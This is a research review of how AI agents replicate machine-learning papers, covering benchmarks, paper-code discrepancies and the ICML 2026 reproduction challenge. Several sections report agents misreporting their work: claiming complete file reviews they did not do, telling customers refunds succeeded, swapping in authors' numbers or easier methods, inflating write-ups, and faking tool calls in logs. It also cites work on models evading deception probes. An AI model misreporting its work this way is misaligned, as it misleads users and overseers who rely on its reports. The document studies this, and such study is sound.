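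One episode in the TabPFN run is close to replication. The Opus agent compared its detector with D3M, an existing method for detecting harmful changes in data. D3M's code was public, but the agent wrote its own version and reported beating it. Nguyen asked why and requested a comparison with the original code. The agent's automated reviewer had already raised the same weakness. Nguyen thought the paper's only respectable result was that its detector beat D3M and one other method on artificially altered data. Nobody has shown that the rebuilt D3M was worse than the original, but the result depended on baselines the agent may have weakened without knowing it.

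Nguyen also found two descriptions of the agent's own detector. The main text described a published statistical test, while an appendix described a single cut-off value, which is much simpler. He could not tell which one had produced the results.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make the results look better. Their evidence comes from five runs, two of them pilots with the model's reasoning switched off. They disclose that some of the core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The co-authors disagree about whether the failures reflect poor judgement, a lack of creativity or an inability to abandon an early idea.

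### Methods that were simple from the start

Some agents choose a simple method before anything has gone wrong. Wang and colleagues found that most errors in their agents' conclusions came from planning the research or interpreting the results, rather than from writing and running the code. A language model proposed a label for each error, and the researchers checked it.

Their categories don't isolate simplification. "Method deviation" covers any design that differs from the published one, whether or not it is simpler. "Laziness" means running the experiment on very few samples, and "premature termination" means writing the scripts but stopping before running them. These agents never saw the published method, so choosing another one was part of the task and does not count as drift. The runs date mainly from August 2025 and used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

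Wang and colleagues' main example concerns racial bias in medical predictions. The published study removed every sign of a patient's race from the clinical notes, added back a single label, and compared a model's predictions across labels. They report that every agent in every run skipped the first step and added labels to notes that still contained other clues to the patient's race. Without this control, those clues can blur the effect of the label.

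One of the agent reports that the researchers reprint contradicts their statement about every run. In it, the agent says it removed all references to race and ethnicity from the notes of 100 patients, then made five copies of each that differed only in the label. Either the agent claimed a step it had not carried out or the researchers' statement is wrong, and they do not resolve the contradiction. If the agent did remove the references, it may instead have failed to find the published bias because it was comparing only 182 of the model's 500 responses, having been unable to read the rest.

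## How much of the difference comes from what papers leave out?

An agent might deliver a simpler method because the paper was too vague to follow. Authors write under page limits for readers who know the field, and they leave out settings and steps that a replicator needs. If such gaps caused most simplified reimplementations, people should struggle with the same papers, and agents should do much better once someone fills the gaps. Researchers have tested both predictions, but none of their studies separates cases where agents guessed missing details wrongly from cases where they omitted parts that the paper describes.

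### People working from the text

People also struggle to reproduce papers without the authors' code. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) describes trying to reproduce 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 this way. He succeeded with 162 (63.5%). Raff was not a beginner, as he had written his own machine-learning library, but he still failed to reproduce more than a third of the papers.

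His 63.5% isn't comparable to the 21% that the best agent averaged in PaperBench's main experiment. He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and a method reported as 700 times faster could pass if his version was 300 times faster. He also had no deadline, and one paper took him four and a half years, on and off.

The best evidence that missing information held him back comes from his emails. He sent questions about 50 papers to their authors and got replies about 26, of which he reproduced 22. He reproduced one of the 24 papers for which he got no reply. He reproduced about 68% of the papers he didn't ask about, so he probably wrote mainly when he was stuck, and a reply usually let him reproduce the paper.

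There are other possible explanations. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) raises the possibility that authors who knew their results would hold up were more willing to help. Raff suggests that getting a reply may have motivated him to keep trying.

He also found that he reproduced papers more often when the authors specified their hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that people choose before training. He gives four main reasons for his failures: unclear notation, missing steps, equations whose derivatives the authors did not work out, and missing hyperparameters or other small details that made a big difference. He did not record these reasons at the time and lists them from memory, and he was the only person doing the work.

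Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, worked under a time limit, as agents do. They took 30 highly cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016, set aside eight whose data or hardware they could not get, and spent at most 40 hours on each of the others. They reproduced, at least in part, six of the seven papers (86%) for which they had the original code and data, and five of the fifteen (33%) for which they had only the data and had to write the code themselves. Both groups are small.

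The gap between 86% and 33% can't all be attributed to what the papers leave out, because having the authors' code also saves the work of writing it. Of the ten papers that the team could not reproduce from the data alone, they list the time limit as a cause for seven and the article's text for only two. The team may have spent some of that time guessing, since their most common problem was an ambiguous description of the implementation. Data problems were more strongly associated with failure than ambiguous descriptions were, for instance when the version of a dataset the team found online did not match the one in the paper.

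### Deleting functions from working code

Researchers can control how much information an agent is missing. In AutoExperiment, Kim and colleagues do this by deleting functions for the agent to rewrite. They chose four papers that other researchers had already replicated and whose text closely matched the code, then picked 85 functions, averaging 26 lines, that the experiments depend on.

Each task removes one to five functions from the original code. The agent gets the rest of the code, the commands that run the experiments, and the paper with all its numerical results deleted, so it doesn't know what results to aim for. It has 30 minutes, 50 actions and $1 of model use. To pass, it must report results that are all within 5% of the original code's.

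| Model | One function removed (% passed) | Two functions removed (% passed) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 35.3 | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.1 | 2.1 |

With five functions removed, most models passed almost nothing. Multiplying probabilities explains much of this drop. If an agent writes one function correctly 36.5% of the time and each success is independent, it will get two right about 13% of the time and five right less than 1% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 9.6% on two functions is only a little below that 13%. The drop is therefore weak evidence that agents lose track of a method as they write more of it, though GPT-4o-mini fell well below the 7% that multiplication predicts.

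The team also varied what the agent could read. With one function missing, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it, because it could often work out the function from the surrounding code. The paper mattered more as more code went missing, and with four functions removed, the agent without the paper failed every task. Hand-picked passages about the missing functions did not help significantly more than the whole paper. The team noticed that agents often copied the style of the neighbouring code instead of following the text.

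These agents failed about two thirds of the easiest tasks, on papers the team had chosen for being clear enough to reproduce. GPT-4o's pass rate rose from 35.3% on one attempt to 48.2% on the best of five, with the same inputs. It therefore had enough information for those extra tasks, unless it guessed a missing detail correctly. Crashes are a simpler explanation for many of the failures, since 69.4% of first attempts did not run.

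Kim and colleagues presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, but the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer agents would probably pass more tasks. The team also did not record whether a wrong function was simpler than the original or just wrong.

### Supplying the missing details

*SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether missing details explain the difference. It has 100 tasks drawn from 36 language-processing papers from 2024. In each task, a model writes one function in the paper's code repository. It gets the passage that describes the algorithm, a specification of the function's inputs and outputs, and access to the full paper, the works it cites and the rest of the code.

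The benchmark scores understanding separately from working code. To measure understanding, it asks the model to label each step of its code with a comment. The steps become the nodes of a graph, and a link joins two steps when one uses a value that the other produced. GPT-4o then matches this graph against a reference graph made from the authors' code:

reasoning graph accuracy = sum of the weights of matched steps + sum of the weights of matched links

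More complicated steps have larger weights. The main measure of the code itself is execution accuracy, the share of tasks in which the function gives the right output on all ten test cases.

Without tools, the models averaged 0.731 on the reasoning graph, but none got more than 8% of the functions right. Xiang and colleagues then let them search the paper, its references and the repository, and test their code. With these tools, the models got an average of 23.5% of the functions right, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 39%.

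The models therefore seem to have understood far more than they could implement. But the graph score may overstate their understanding, because a model can paraphrase the algorithm's description in its comments and then write code that does something else.

Next, the researchers compared all 100 functions with the papers by hand and listed every detail that a paper omitted or that conflicted with the code. They gave these lists to three models, which kept their search tools:

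| Model | Correct with the paper alone (%) | Correct with the missing details added (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 | 47 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 18 | 22 |

Providing the details removed about a third of DeepSeek-V3's failures (25 of 78, net), but only about one in twenty of the other two models' failures. For those two models, the figures don't support Xiang and colleagues' conclusion that missing or inconsistent descriptions largely cause the failures. DeepSeek-V3 still failed 53 tasks when it had the details.

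Some of the remaining failures were coding errors. About a quarter of the programs written with the full set of tools had syntax errors, mostly because the model misused functions from the repository. Other failures may not have been real, because a valid implementation of the algorithm can give slightly different outputs from the authors' version.

Models also missed details that they could have looked up, and these can be mistaken for details the paper left out. Over the whole benchmark, the three versions of o3-mini averaged about 56 searches of the paper each, less than one per task. The five models without built-in reasoning averaged about 245.

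The missing details were mostly small. Xiang and colleagues' examples include the batch size, a guard against division by zero, the way to split the data, and the rule for stopping training early. Any of these can change a score, but a model can still try to build the method when one is missing.

### Asking the authors first

For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues tried to fill the gaps in the papers before the agent started. They wrote an addendum for each of the twenty papers, with clarifications from the paper's authors and notes on which parts the agent could ignore. The agents and the human experts received the same addendum. Since an author had also helped with each rubric, the addendum could cover details that the graders would check but the paper didn't fully explain.

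The team did not run any agents without the addendum, so its effect is unknown, and it probably did not fill every gap in the papers. But the failures that stood out in the logs had little to do with missing details. Agents stopped early and did not carry out their own sensible, multi-step plans. When an agent skips a training stage that is in its plan, the cause can't be that the paper left the stage out. The human experts also overtook o1 using the same documents, so the paper and addendum contained more than o1 had managed to use.

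### When the authors' code does something else

A paper can also describe its own experiment incorrectly. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 cases, from 72 papers, in which the code differs from the paper in a way that matters scientifically. The cases come from complaints posted on GitHub and reports of attempts to reproduce published work. They exclude ordinary bugs, and default settings that a user can change to match the paper.

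In one case, the paper describes a layer that multiplies its input by one learned value and adds another. The code first passes both values through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. An agent that followed the paper would build a layer that could multiply by five or add a negative number, which the layer in the code can't do. The agent's results might then differ from the published ones because the paper left out the sigmoid.

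In 55% of the cases, as in this one, the code and the text describe different operations. In about a third, the code contains an important component that the paper never mentions. An agent that leaves it out builds a simpler method than the authors did, and the authors are to blame. In the remaining cases, the paper describes a step that the code lacks, so an agent that follows the paper would build something the authors may never have run.

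Baumgärtner and Gurevych list some innocent reasons why a paper and its code may differ. One person may write the code and another the paper, and authors may simplify the text to make it readable or change the code after writing the paper.

Their 92 cases can't show how common the problem is, because they came from places where people report problems. The two researchers looked more closely at 20 of the papers. They combined the known cases with others that language models had found and the researchers had checked, and counted 129 discrepancies, more than six per paper. However, some of the repositories in the collection are reimplementations by other people, so not every discrepancy is the authors' own.

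*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects 7,553 GitHub reports of problems in reproducing 1,149 machine-learning papers from released code. Between 52% and 59% of the reports, depending on the group of papers, concern a "silent wrong setup". This category includes code settings that differ from the paper's, but also inconsistencies within the released files, so the percentages don't measure conflicts between paper and code alone. The collection includes only papers with at least one reported problem, so it can't show how common these problems are among machine-learning papers in general.

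They also asked agents to predict the reported problems by reading the files without running them. On papers from 2026, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 pinpointed 25.4% of the problems when it had both the paper and the code, and 20.9% when it had only the code. Some problems can be found only by comparing the code with what the authors said they did.

People often fail to reproduce a paper fully even when they have all its code and data. *CORE-Bench* (2024) reviews 28 human attempts under these conditions, from a 2022 reproducibility challenge, and ten of them reproduced the paper only partially. A grader who checks only whether the final number matches will therefore fail some faithful replications.

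### How far the excuse reaches

Suppose the paper on the invented review classifier omits the learning rate and doesn't mention that its code discards reviews shorter than ten words. An agent builds all twelve layers and both stages, guesses a learning rate, keeps the short reviews and gets 89%. At least part of the three-point gap from the published result is due to the paper's omissions.

Missing details don't explain why an agent skips stage one and gets 87%, because the paper describes that stage. Even if the paper doesn't give the share of words to blank out, the agent could have picked a common value and run the stage. The same is true of the tree search that Trehan and Chopra's agent dropped, since the plan specified it.

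A harder case is a component that the authors name but do not define, such as a "consistency loss" with no formula. Any version the agent writes is a guess, so leaving the loss out may be as defensible as inventing one. But the agent still knows that it left out part of the method, and it can say so.

Nobody has measured how often each of these situations occurs. In Xiang and colleagues' test, missing details accounted for between a twentieth and a third of the failures, but each task involved a single function with working code around it. An agent that rebuilds a whole paper has to settle many more details, so the share could be higher. Running PaperBench with and without the authors' clarifications would give a better estimate.

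## Do agents report what they changed?

Many readers see only the agent's summary of a replication, so the agent has to report a missing training stage or a substitute baseline there. Researchers have compared summaries with run logs to test whether they are accurate, but mostly for other kinds of work, such as reviewing files or handling customer requests. The best data on replication come from Salunkhe and colleagues, who recorded both the agent's and the auditor's verdict on each run.

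### Claimed and confirmed reproductions

In one benchmark, four agents each attempted to reproduce 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. After each attempt, the agent filled in a form rating the outcome as reproduced, partial, not reproduced or could not run. The agents returned a readable rating in 359 of the 400 attempts and claimed a reproduction in 128. An auditor confirmed 73 of those claims.

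| Agent | Reproductions claimed | Reproductions confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 27 |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Spark 1.2, combined | 66 | 36 |

These totals set a minimum for the number of unsupported claims, though they don't show which of the claimed runs the auditor confirmed. The auditor confirmed only 10 of MiniMax's runs, so at least 33 of its 43 claims were unsupported. By the same reasoning, the same is true of at least 30 of the 66 claims by Qwen and Muse Spark. In total, at least 63 of the 128 claims, or about half, were unsupported, even if all of DeepSeek's were supported.

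DeepSeek erred in the other direction and did not claim at least eight of its confirmed reproductions. It may have returned no readable rating for some of them, or applied a stricter standard than the auditor. One of its runs tested LayerNorm Scaling, a change to how language models are trained. The agent measured a perplexity (how badly the model predicts text) of 24.93, close enough to the paper's 25.76 to count as reproduced. But the method beat its baseline by only 0.14 in the agent's runs, compared with 0.97 in the paper. An agent comparing those improvements could reasonably have rated the result partial.

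The auditor also makes mistakes. Three people graded the runs without seeing its verdicts, and its "reproduced" verdicts agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.82 (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect agreement). Errors this frequent could explain some of the mismatches, but probably not most of MiniMax's.

A wrong rating doesn't always mean that the agent hid a simplification. It may have run the complete method with the wrong set of trained weights and sincerely reported success.

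### What agents wrote about their changes

The form has a required field called `changes_made`, which Salunkhe and colleagues define as "Deviations from the released reference". An agent that skipped a training stage should report that there. But the definition suits patches to released code better than methods rebuilt from a paper. A third of the papers have no author-released code, and an agent reproducing one of them might not think of a smaller network as a deviation from anything released.

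The agent also fills in the form after the scaffold has removed its tools, so it can't reopen its code to check what it changed. In long runs the scaffold replaces old tool output with placeholders, so the evidence of an early shortcut may be gone by then. The agent can also record the change in a separate report, which it writes while it still has its tools.

In its main results, the team does not report how often agents filled in the field truthfully. It does say that in the successful runs, agents that patched released code disclosed the patch and showed that it did not change the graded computation. In one such run, DeepSeek was reproducing TabDPT, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The paper's evaluation script crashed on five datasets with more than ten classes. The agent fixed the fault, tested the fix on all five, and got within 0.002 of each of the paper's four values.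 The auditor recorded the disclosed patch as a minor note and scored the run 8 out of 10.

In the LayerNorm Scaling run, the agent found that the released code never applied the method, because the script converted the method's name to lower case and then compared it with a name in capitals. The agent corrected the comparison and, before starting any training, confirmed that the model's outputs now differed from the baseline's. It disclosed this patch as well.

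Both patches brought the run closer to the published method, so the agent had no reason to hide them. Under the rubric, the auditor also gives credit for a clear record of how the agent got its number, so a run with a concealed patch would be less likely to count as a success. Good disclosure in successful runs is therefore weak evidence that agents disclose their changes in failed runs, where simplification is more likely.

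The auditor gave 55 runs a zero for an "integrity break", a rubric category that covers dishonest reporting but can also include measuring the wrong weights or dataset. But in three runs, the agent ran the right experiment and missed the target, and the auditor lowered the score to zero only because of what the agent wrote in its self-report.

### False claims of completion in other work

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents had read the files they were asked to review. The study has five tasks and 1,140 runs across twelve models. One task is to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief, another is to vet a collection of mathematical proofs, and the other three are code reviews, including a security audit of a billing service. None involves replicating a paper or writing research code.

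The study defines overclaiming as asserting, in the final response, an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. The test for whether an agent read a file is lenient, requiring only that at least one line unique to that file appeared in its tool output. An LLM judge then classified each incomplete review by whether the agent admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or claimed to have reviewed everything.

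Agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). They claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these, said nothing about the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. The silence is worse than it looks, because the instructions asked agents to say how they had scoped the review. Models also differed in how they misled the reader:

| Model (100 runs each) | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
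|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 |

A model that is cautious on one task can overclaim on another. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed fewer reproductions than it achieved in Salunkhe's benchmark, but it misled the reader in 57 of its 67 incomplete file reviews. This may be because a replication has a published number to check against and a file review does not.

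Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more (76.8%), but they had warned the reader.

These rates shouldn't be applied to replications. The team used large file collections because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. But they did not break any tools or pressure the agents to lie, and every collection fit in the models' input, so agents can evidently overclaim on ordinary, feasible work.

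In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied a similar error that he calls false success, in which an agent says it has completed a task but the system's state shows otherwise. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a refund has gone through when the database has no record of it.

One of Advani's two sources was 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Agents failed in 1,730 of these runs and claimed success in 616 of the failures (35.6%). This rate ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. He identified the claims by matching phrases such as "successfully", and a manual check of 200 cases agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time.

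His other source was AppWorld, where older models such as GPT-4o carry out tasks in apps for email, payments and shopping. The agent records success or failure in a database, so he did not have to interpret its wording. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. This figure excludes two agent designs that always recorded success when they finished.

Advani's tasks did not include research code either, and he leaves open whether his findings extend to open-ended programming or scientific reasoning. His most relevant finding for replication may be that agents claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and about 47% on retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. There were only 15 false successes in telecom, and the three areas differ in other ways, so he treats the link to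 checking as a hypothesis.

*AgentSWE* (2026) comes closer to research work, with coding agents that build and improve other agents. It compared each agent's final report with the log, the delivered files and the feedback the agent had received during development. In all nine reports that this record did not support, the agent claimed to have completed the task. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. Admissions of partial completion or failure therefore seem more trustworthy than claims of success.

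Six of the nine unsupported reports came from tasks that required building a new agent. In four of those, the coding agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, described what its finished program produced in two test cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies false statements in coding agents' reports, of which 235 (69.3%) overstate the success of the task. In one case, the agent had to replace text boxes with a drop-down menu. It changed one form, the program built without errors, and the agent reported that all the changes were in place, though other controls on the same page still used text boxes. An agent replicating a paper could similarly treat a training script that finishes as proof that it has built the whole method.

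### Overexcited write-ups

Some summaries mislead through their tone. Trehan and Chopra use "overexcitement" to describe how agents in their four research projects reported success despite clear failures and exaggerated the importance of their work. When writing papers, Claude Code called its work "the first ever paper" in an area or claimed "seminal contributions", regardless of the results.

They trace part of the problem to how the agents passed information along. The agent that evaluated the experiments relied on the coding agent's report files rather than the raw logs, so it saw the positive results listed at the top and missed the failures underneath. In a replication, a separate writing agent could present a simplified method as the full one simply because the coding agent's notes did not mention the change.

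Overexcitement also affected the project that led to a published paper. The first automated draft emphasised the positive findings and played down the fact that some outputs were degenerate and some results were not statistically significant. People had to step in to get these limitations reported properly. Salunkhe's team cites similar evidence from MLReplicate, a benchmark of papers written by AI systems, in which human reviewers often found fabricated or unsupported claims.

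Trehan and Chopra suspect that overexcitement comes from training that rewards models for being agreeable, but they didn't test this. They also don't say how often it occurs, and their examples come from four projects.

### Four ways to handle a change

Suppose again that an agent rebuilds the invented review classifier but skips stage one, the training on unlabelled reviews. The agent could disclose the omission, mention it only in the code, say nothing about it, or describe the result as the paper's two-stage method.

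Disclosure is the best documented of the four. The patches to TabDPT and LayerNorm Scaling were disclosed, but they were repairs. The best example of a disclosed change of method is the published paper from Trehan and Chopra's project. It tested whether semantic entropy (SE), which samples several answers to the same prompt and measures how much their meanings vary, can detect attempts to get round a model's safety training. The original technique treats two answers as equivalent if each implies the other, but the agents' version compared numerical representations of the answers. The abstract states that the implementation was adapted and limits the conclusion to "this SE variant". People edited the paper in two rounds, partly to tone down its claims, so the disclosure may not be entirely the agents' work.

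If an agent writes "stage one not implemented" in a code comment but omits this from its summary, only a reader who opens the file will find out. The Hanabi agent wrote similar notes, calling its code a skeleton and a short reference prototype. Trehan and Chopra quote the notes but do not report whether the agent repeated them in a summary. *AgentSWE* describes a closer case, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash recorded four performance regressions in the version it delivered but left them out of its final report. Those regressions did not concern the method, however. None of these studies documents an agent noting a simplification in a code comment and then leaving it out of its summary.

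Omissions that an agent never mentions are the hardest to find, because someone has to compare the code with the paper. The best evidence that agents leave omissions unreported is the 213 incomplete file reviews in which they did not mention the gap. The closest example involving a research method is the image-reconstruction project, where a probable bug in the code kept the new loss from training the network it was meant to train. The published account does not include what the agent reported about this. None of these studies contains a confirmed case of an agent replicating a paper, dropping a component and mentioning the omission nowhere.

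An agent misleads readers most when it calls the simpler version the paper's method. The closest example is the tree-search project, which was still called "Stochastic-DTS" after the agent had dropped the search. The original method came from the project's own plan, so this is not quite a replication. These studies contain no equally clear example from a published paper.

### Did the agent know?

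An agent that gives a false report may not know it is false. It may have lost track of what it built or trusted another agent's account. Smyth and colleagues point out that Anthropic acknowledges the second problem in Claude Opus 5, which can pass on claims from its subagents (helper agents it starts) without checking them.

To show that an agent knew it had skipped stage one, researchers would first need evidence that it had this information when it wrote the report. An earlier message in which the agent said it was skipping the stage would count if that message was still in its input at the end. Reasoning in which the agent considered mentioning the omission and decided against it would be stronger evidence. Researchers could also ask the agent whether stage one had run, after it had submitted its report and lost access to its files. If it correctly said no, it probably had the information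 when it wrote the report.

Smyth and colleagues' study meets part of the first condition, because the files fitted in the models' input and the agent's context included a record of which ones it had opened. But an agent can have that record without using it to count what it missed. The researchers deliberately defined overclaiming without reference to intent, and they did not question the agents afterwards, partly to avoid signalling that this was a test. They suggest two explanations, which they did not test. Training may reward convincing summaries, or it may use tasks so easy that models never learn to distinguish finishing a task from saying they have finished it.

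Advani examined the reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the model with the highest rate of false success on customer-service tasks. Without checking the state of the system, the model reasoned that the action should have worked and told the customer that it had. This looks more like a failure to check than a deliberate lie, although written reasoning may not show everything that influenced the answer.

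Some runs in Salunkhe and colleagues' benchmark show that the agent knew it was making a substitution. In one, DeepSeek had to reproduce a result about circuits, the parts of a language model responsible for a particular behaviour. Before writing any code, it chose a different method from the one the benchmark specified, calling it "the cleanest to implement". It never measured the specified method, and it reported the number from the method it chose. It is unclear from the published account whether the agent disclosed this in its report.

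In nine other runs, the agent missed the target with its own result and instead reported a passing number from the authors' files. The logs contain both numbers, so the agent had the information to report honestly. Some agents may have disclosed the number's source, but the team does not say how many did.

Agents have falsified records elsewhere in ways that look deliberate. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI agents, into the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI model host Hugging Face during a security test. The agents expected a scorer to read their logs, and at least 96 of about 1,300 logs contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The replication studies report no comparable evidence, and Kirgis's team found none in its research agents' logs.

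## What does an agent's failed reproduction say about the paper?

If an agent skips stage one of the invented review classifier without saying so and scores 87%, the published method looks worse than the old baseline, which scored 88%. But the run isn't evidence against the paper's claim, because it didn't test the published method.

Agents produced thousands of verdicts on published papers in the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, which ran from July 15 to August 2, 2026. Hugging Face organised it with AlphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers.

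### The challenge and its rules

Each participant chose a paper accepted at ICML 2026 and set a coding agent to reproduce its major claims from whatever the authors had released. The agent's instructions, in Hugging Face's guide *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required it to attempt a reproduction even if the authors had released no code, data or trained weights. The challenge therefore mixed reruns of released code with replications from the paper.

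The agent published its work as a logbook, a public record with one page for each major claim. It had to attach its scripts and logs, and begin the logbook with a table comparing the scope, hardware and cost of its attempt with those of a full replication.

The rules required the agent to run at least one substantial experiment on rented hardware for every empirical claim, where feasible. It could use a toy setup or synthetic data only when the real setup was unavailable or out of reach. It then had to label the result "toy", explain why it couldn't use the real setup, and not present the result as a full reproduction. Replacing the paper's language model with a similar open one did not count as toy, as long as the model was not the paper's contribution and the agent documented the change.

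Most participants had little computing power. Hugging Face promised $20 of GPU credit to each of the first 750 people who asked, according to its launch page, also titled *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026). That would not cover the training runs in many papers, though participants could pay for more themselves.

An LLM judge, which Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) calls the Logbook Judge, then graded each claim. The clearest account of the scoring is a comment on a post by ProCreations, the second-place participant. According to the commenter, who rebuilt the leaderboard from public files, participants earned two points for each claim the judge marked verified or falsified, one for a toy result, and none for an inconclusive one.

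Both firm verdicts earned the same number of points, so agents had no reason to side with the paper. They did have a reason to avoid "inconclusive", because an agent that could not run the real experiment earned a point for a toy version and nothing for admitting it had no test. The scoring also rewarded volume. The two leaders published 363 and 352 logbooks in 19 days, about nineteen a day each. Some claims are mathematical and take seconds to check, but that pace leaves little time for long training runs.

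### What the agents reported

*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) describes a challenge in which 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers (12%) reproduced in full. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Independent teams got conflicting results on 242 papers.

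None of these percentages is a failure rate for ICML papers, partly because participants picked the papers themselves. Nearly half the papers had no verified claim, but Abid attributes many of the inconclusive results to missing code or data and to tests at limited scale. The 23% is a share of papers, which had about three logbooks each on average, and a paper with more attempts has more chances to receive a negative verdict.

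Conflicting verdicts are the best evidence that a negative verdict can depend on the attempt. The commenter found 405 claims, in 240 papers, that were verified in one logbook and falsified in another. GLM-5.2 judged every logbook, so the conflicts don't come from using different judges. ProCreations had 267 falsified claims, and for 142 of them another participant's agent had received a "verified" verdict on exactly the same wording.

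One conflict concerns a paper on balancing learning rates across a network's layers. A corollary in the paper covers a range of values of a quantity α, up to and including 2/3. ProCreations' agent tested α = 2/3 at 60 network widths and found that the balanced setting was a local maximum there. The judge accepted this as a falsification. Another participant's agent tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three widths. It also found a mismatch at 0.66 but attributed it to slow convergence, and the judge marked the claim verified.

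The commenter defends both verdicts because the judge was told to grade each logbook on the evidence it contained. If so, a verdict applies only to the experiment, and someone still has to work out whether that experiment tested the paper's claim. Here the better test produced the falsification, so another agent's success is no reason to dismiss a failure.

### Five maths problems in place of a training study

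Some logbooks contain no version of the paper's experiment. JIghomena, in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, worked on *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a paper about training a language model against a deception detector. The detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. *The Obfuscation Atlas* claims that this training can make the model honest, leave it blatantly deceptive, or teach it to evade the probe by changing either its activations or its behaviour. The outcome depends on two penalties, one for setting off the detector and one for moving too far from the original model.

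Testing this requires training a model. JIghomena instead sent five problems from MATH-500, a set of maths questions, to Claude Haiku 4.5 through Anthropic's API, which gives no access to the model's weights. Haiku solved two of the five. Its correct answers averaged 349 words and its wrong ones 160.

JIghomena marked three of the paper's five claims inconclusive because they require training. The other two also require training, but JIghomena labelled them toy-scale. In the logbook, JIghomena called the maths results "directionally consistent" with the claim that weak penalties lead models to evade the probe, and "negatively consistent" with the claim that strong penalties can produce honest models that are still capable. The experiment had no probe, no penalties and no test of deception, so the length of five maths answers is not evidence for or against either claim.

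This keeps no part of the published method, so it is not a scaled-down version of it. Hugging Face's guide reserves "toy" for reduced scale or scope, but here the label was applied to a different experiment. JIghomena disclosed the substitution in the logbook, describing the work as a toy-scale reproduction with MATH-500 as a proxy, but someone who sees only a list of verdicts can't tell these two results from a real experiment run on a tenth of the data.

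JIghomena used much the same test in another logbook, where ten maths problems with two attempts each stood in for PipeSD, a system for running language models efficiently across cloud servers and local devices. JIghomena expected four toy-scale points for it. In a third logbook, also called *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena defends the approach as a "faithful API-accessible proxy". These labels and points are JIghomena's estimates, and the judge may have graded the claims differently.

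A smaller run that keeps the published method can also be hard to interpret. One logbook on Hugging Face covers a method for finding where a photograph was taken by matching it with images from another viewpoint. Its verdict is that a claimed 18% result "does not reproduce at reduced scale". We can't tell from the reduced run whether the claim is false or the method needs the full amount of data or training to show its advantage.

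### How the falsifications held up

Besides using the judge, the organisers reviewed claimed falsifications themselves and contacted authors, several of whom confirmed the findings and began corrections. Abid's confirmed cases include a flawed theorem about robustness and a paper whose code used a different loss from the one in its theory. In another paper, padding tokens (filler that brings texts to equal length) had distorted the evaluation.

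Abid also describes counterexamples that appeared only late in a run, so short experiments had missed them. In such a case, an agent that scales down the experiment by stopping early will reproduce a false claim.

Other falsified verdicts did not hold up on review. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) reports that the organisers withdrew one after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. The handful of cases that Abid describes can't show what share of the falsified verdicts would hold up under the same scrutiny.

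Dong and colleagues ran their own audit, although of an easier task. Before the STAI-X 2026 conference published its papers, they had an agent use the authors' code to check 133 tables and figures in 36 of them. Authors first filled in a checklist of what the code was meant to reproduce and what might prevent it. Of the 133 checks, 85 were unsuccessful, but in 68 of those (80%) the audit found no reason to ask the authors for a clarification or repair. The data might be private, for example, or the full experiment too long to run. Three of the 48 successful checks did justify a request.

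A failed check was about three times as likely as a successful one to lead to a request for clarification (20% against 6%). Failure is therefore informative, but four out of five failures still gave the authors nothing to fix. The agent relied partly on the authors' own declarations, so it may have accepted some real problems as declared limitations. A request for clarification is also a much milder finding than a false claim.

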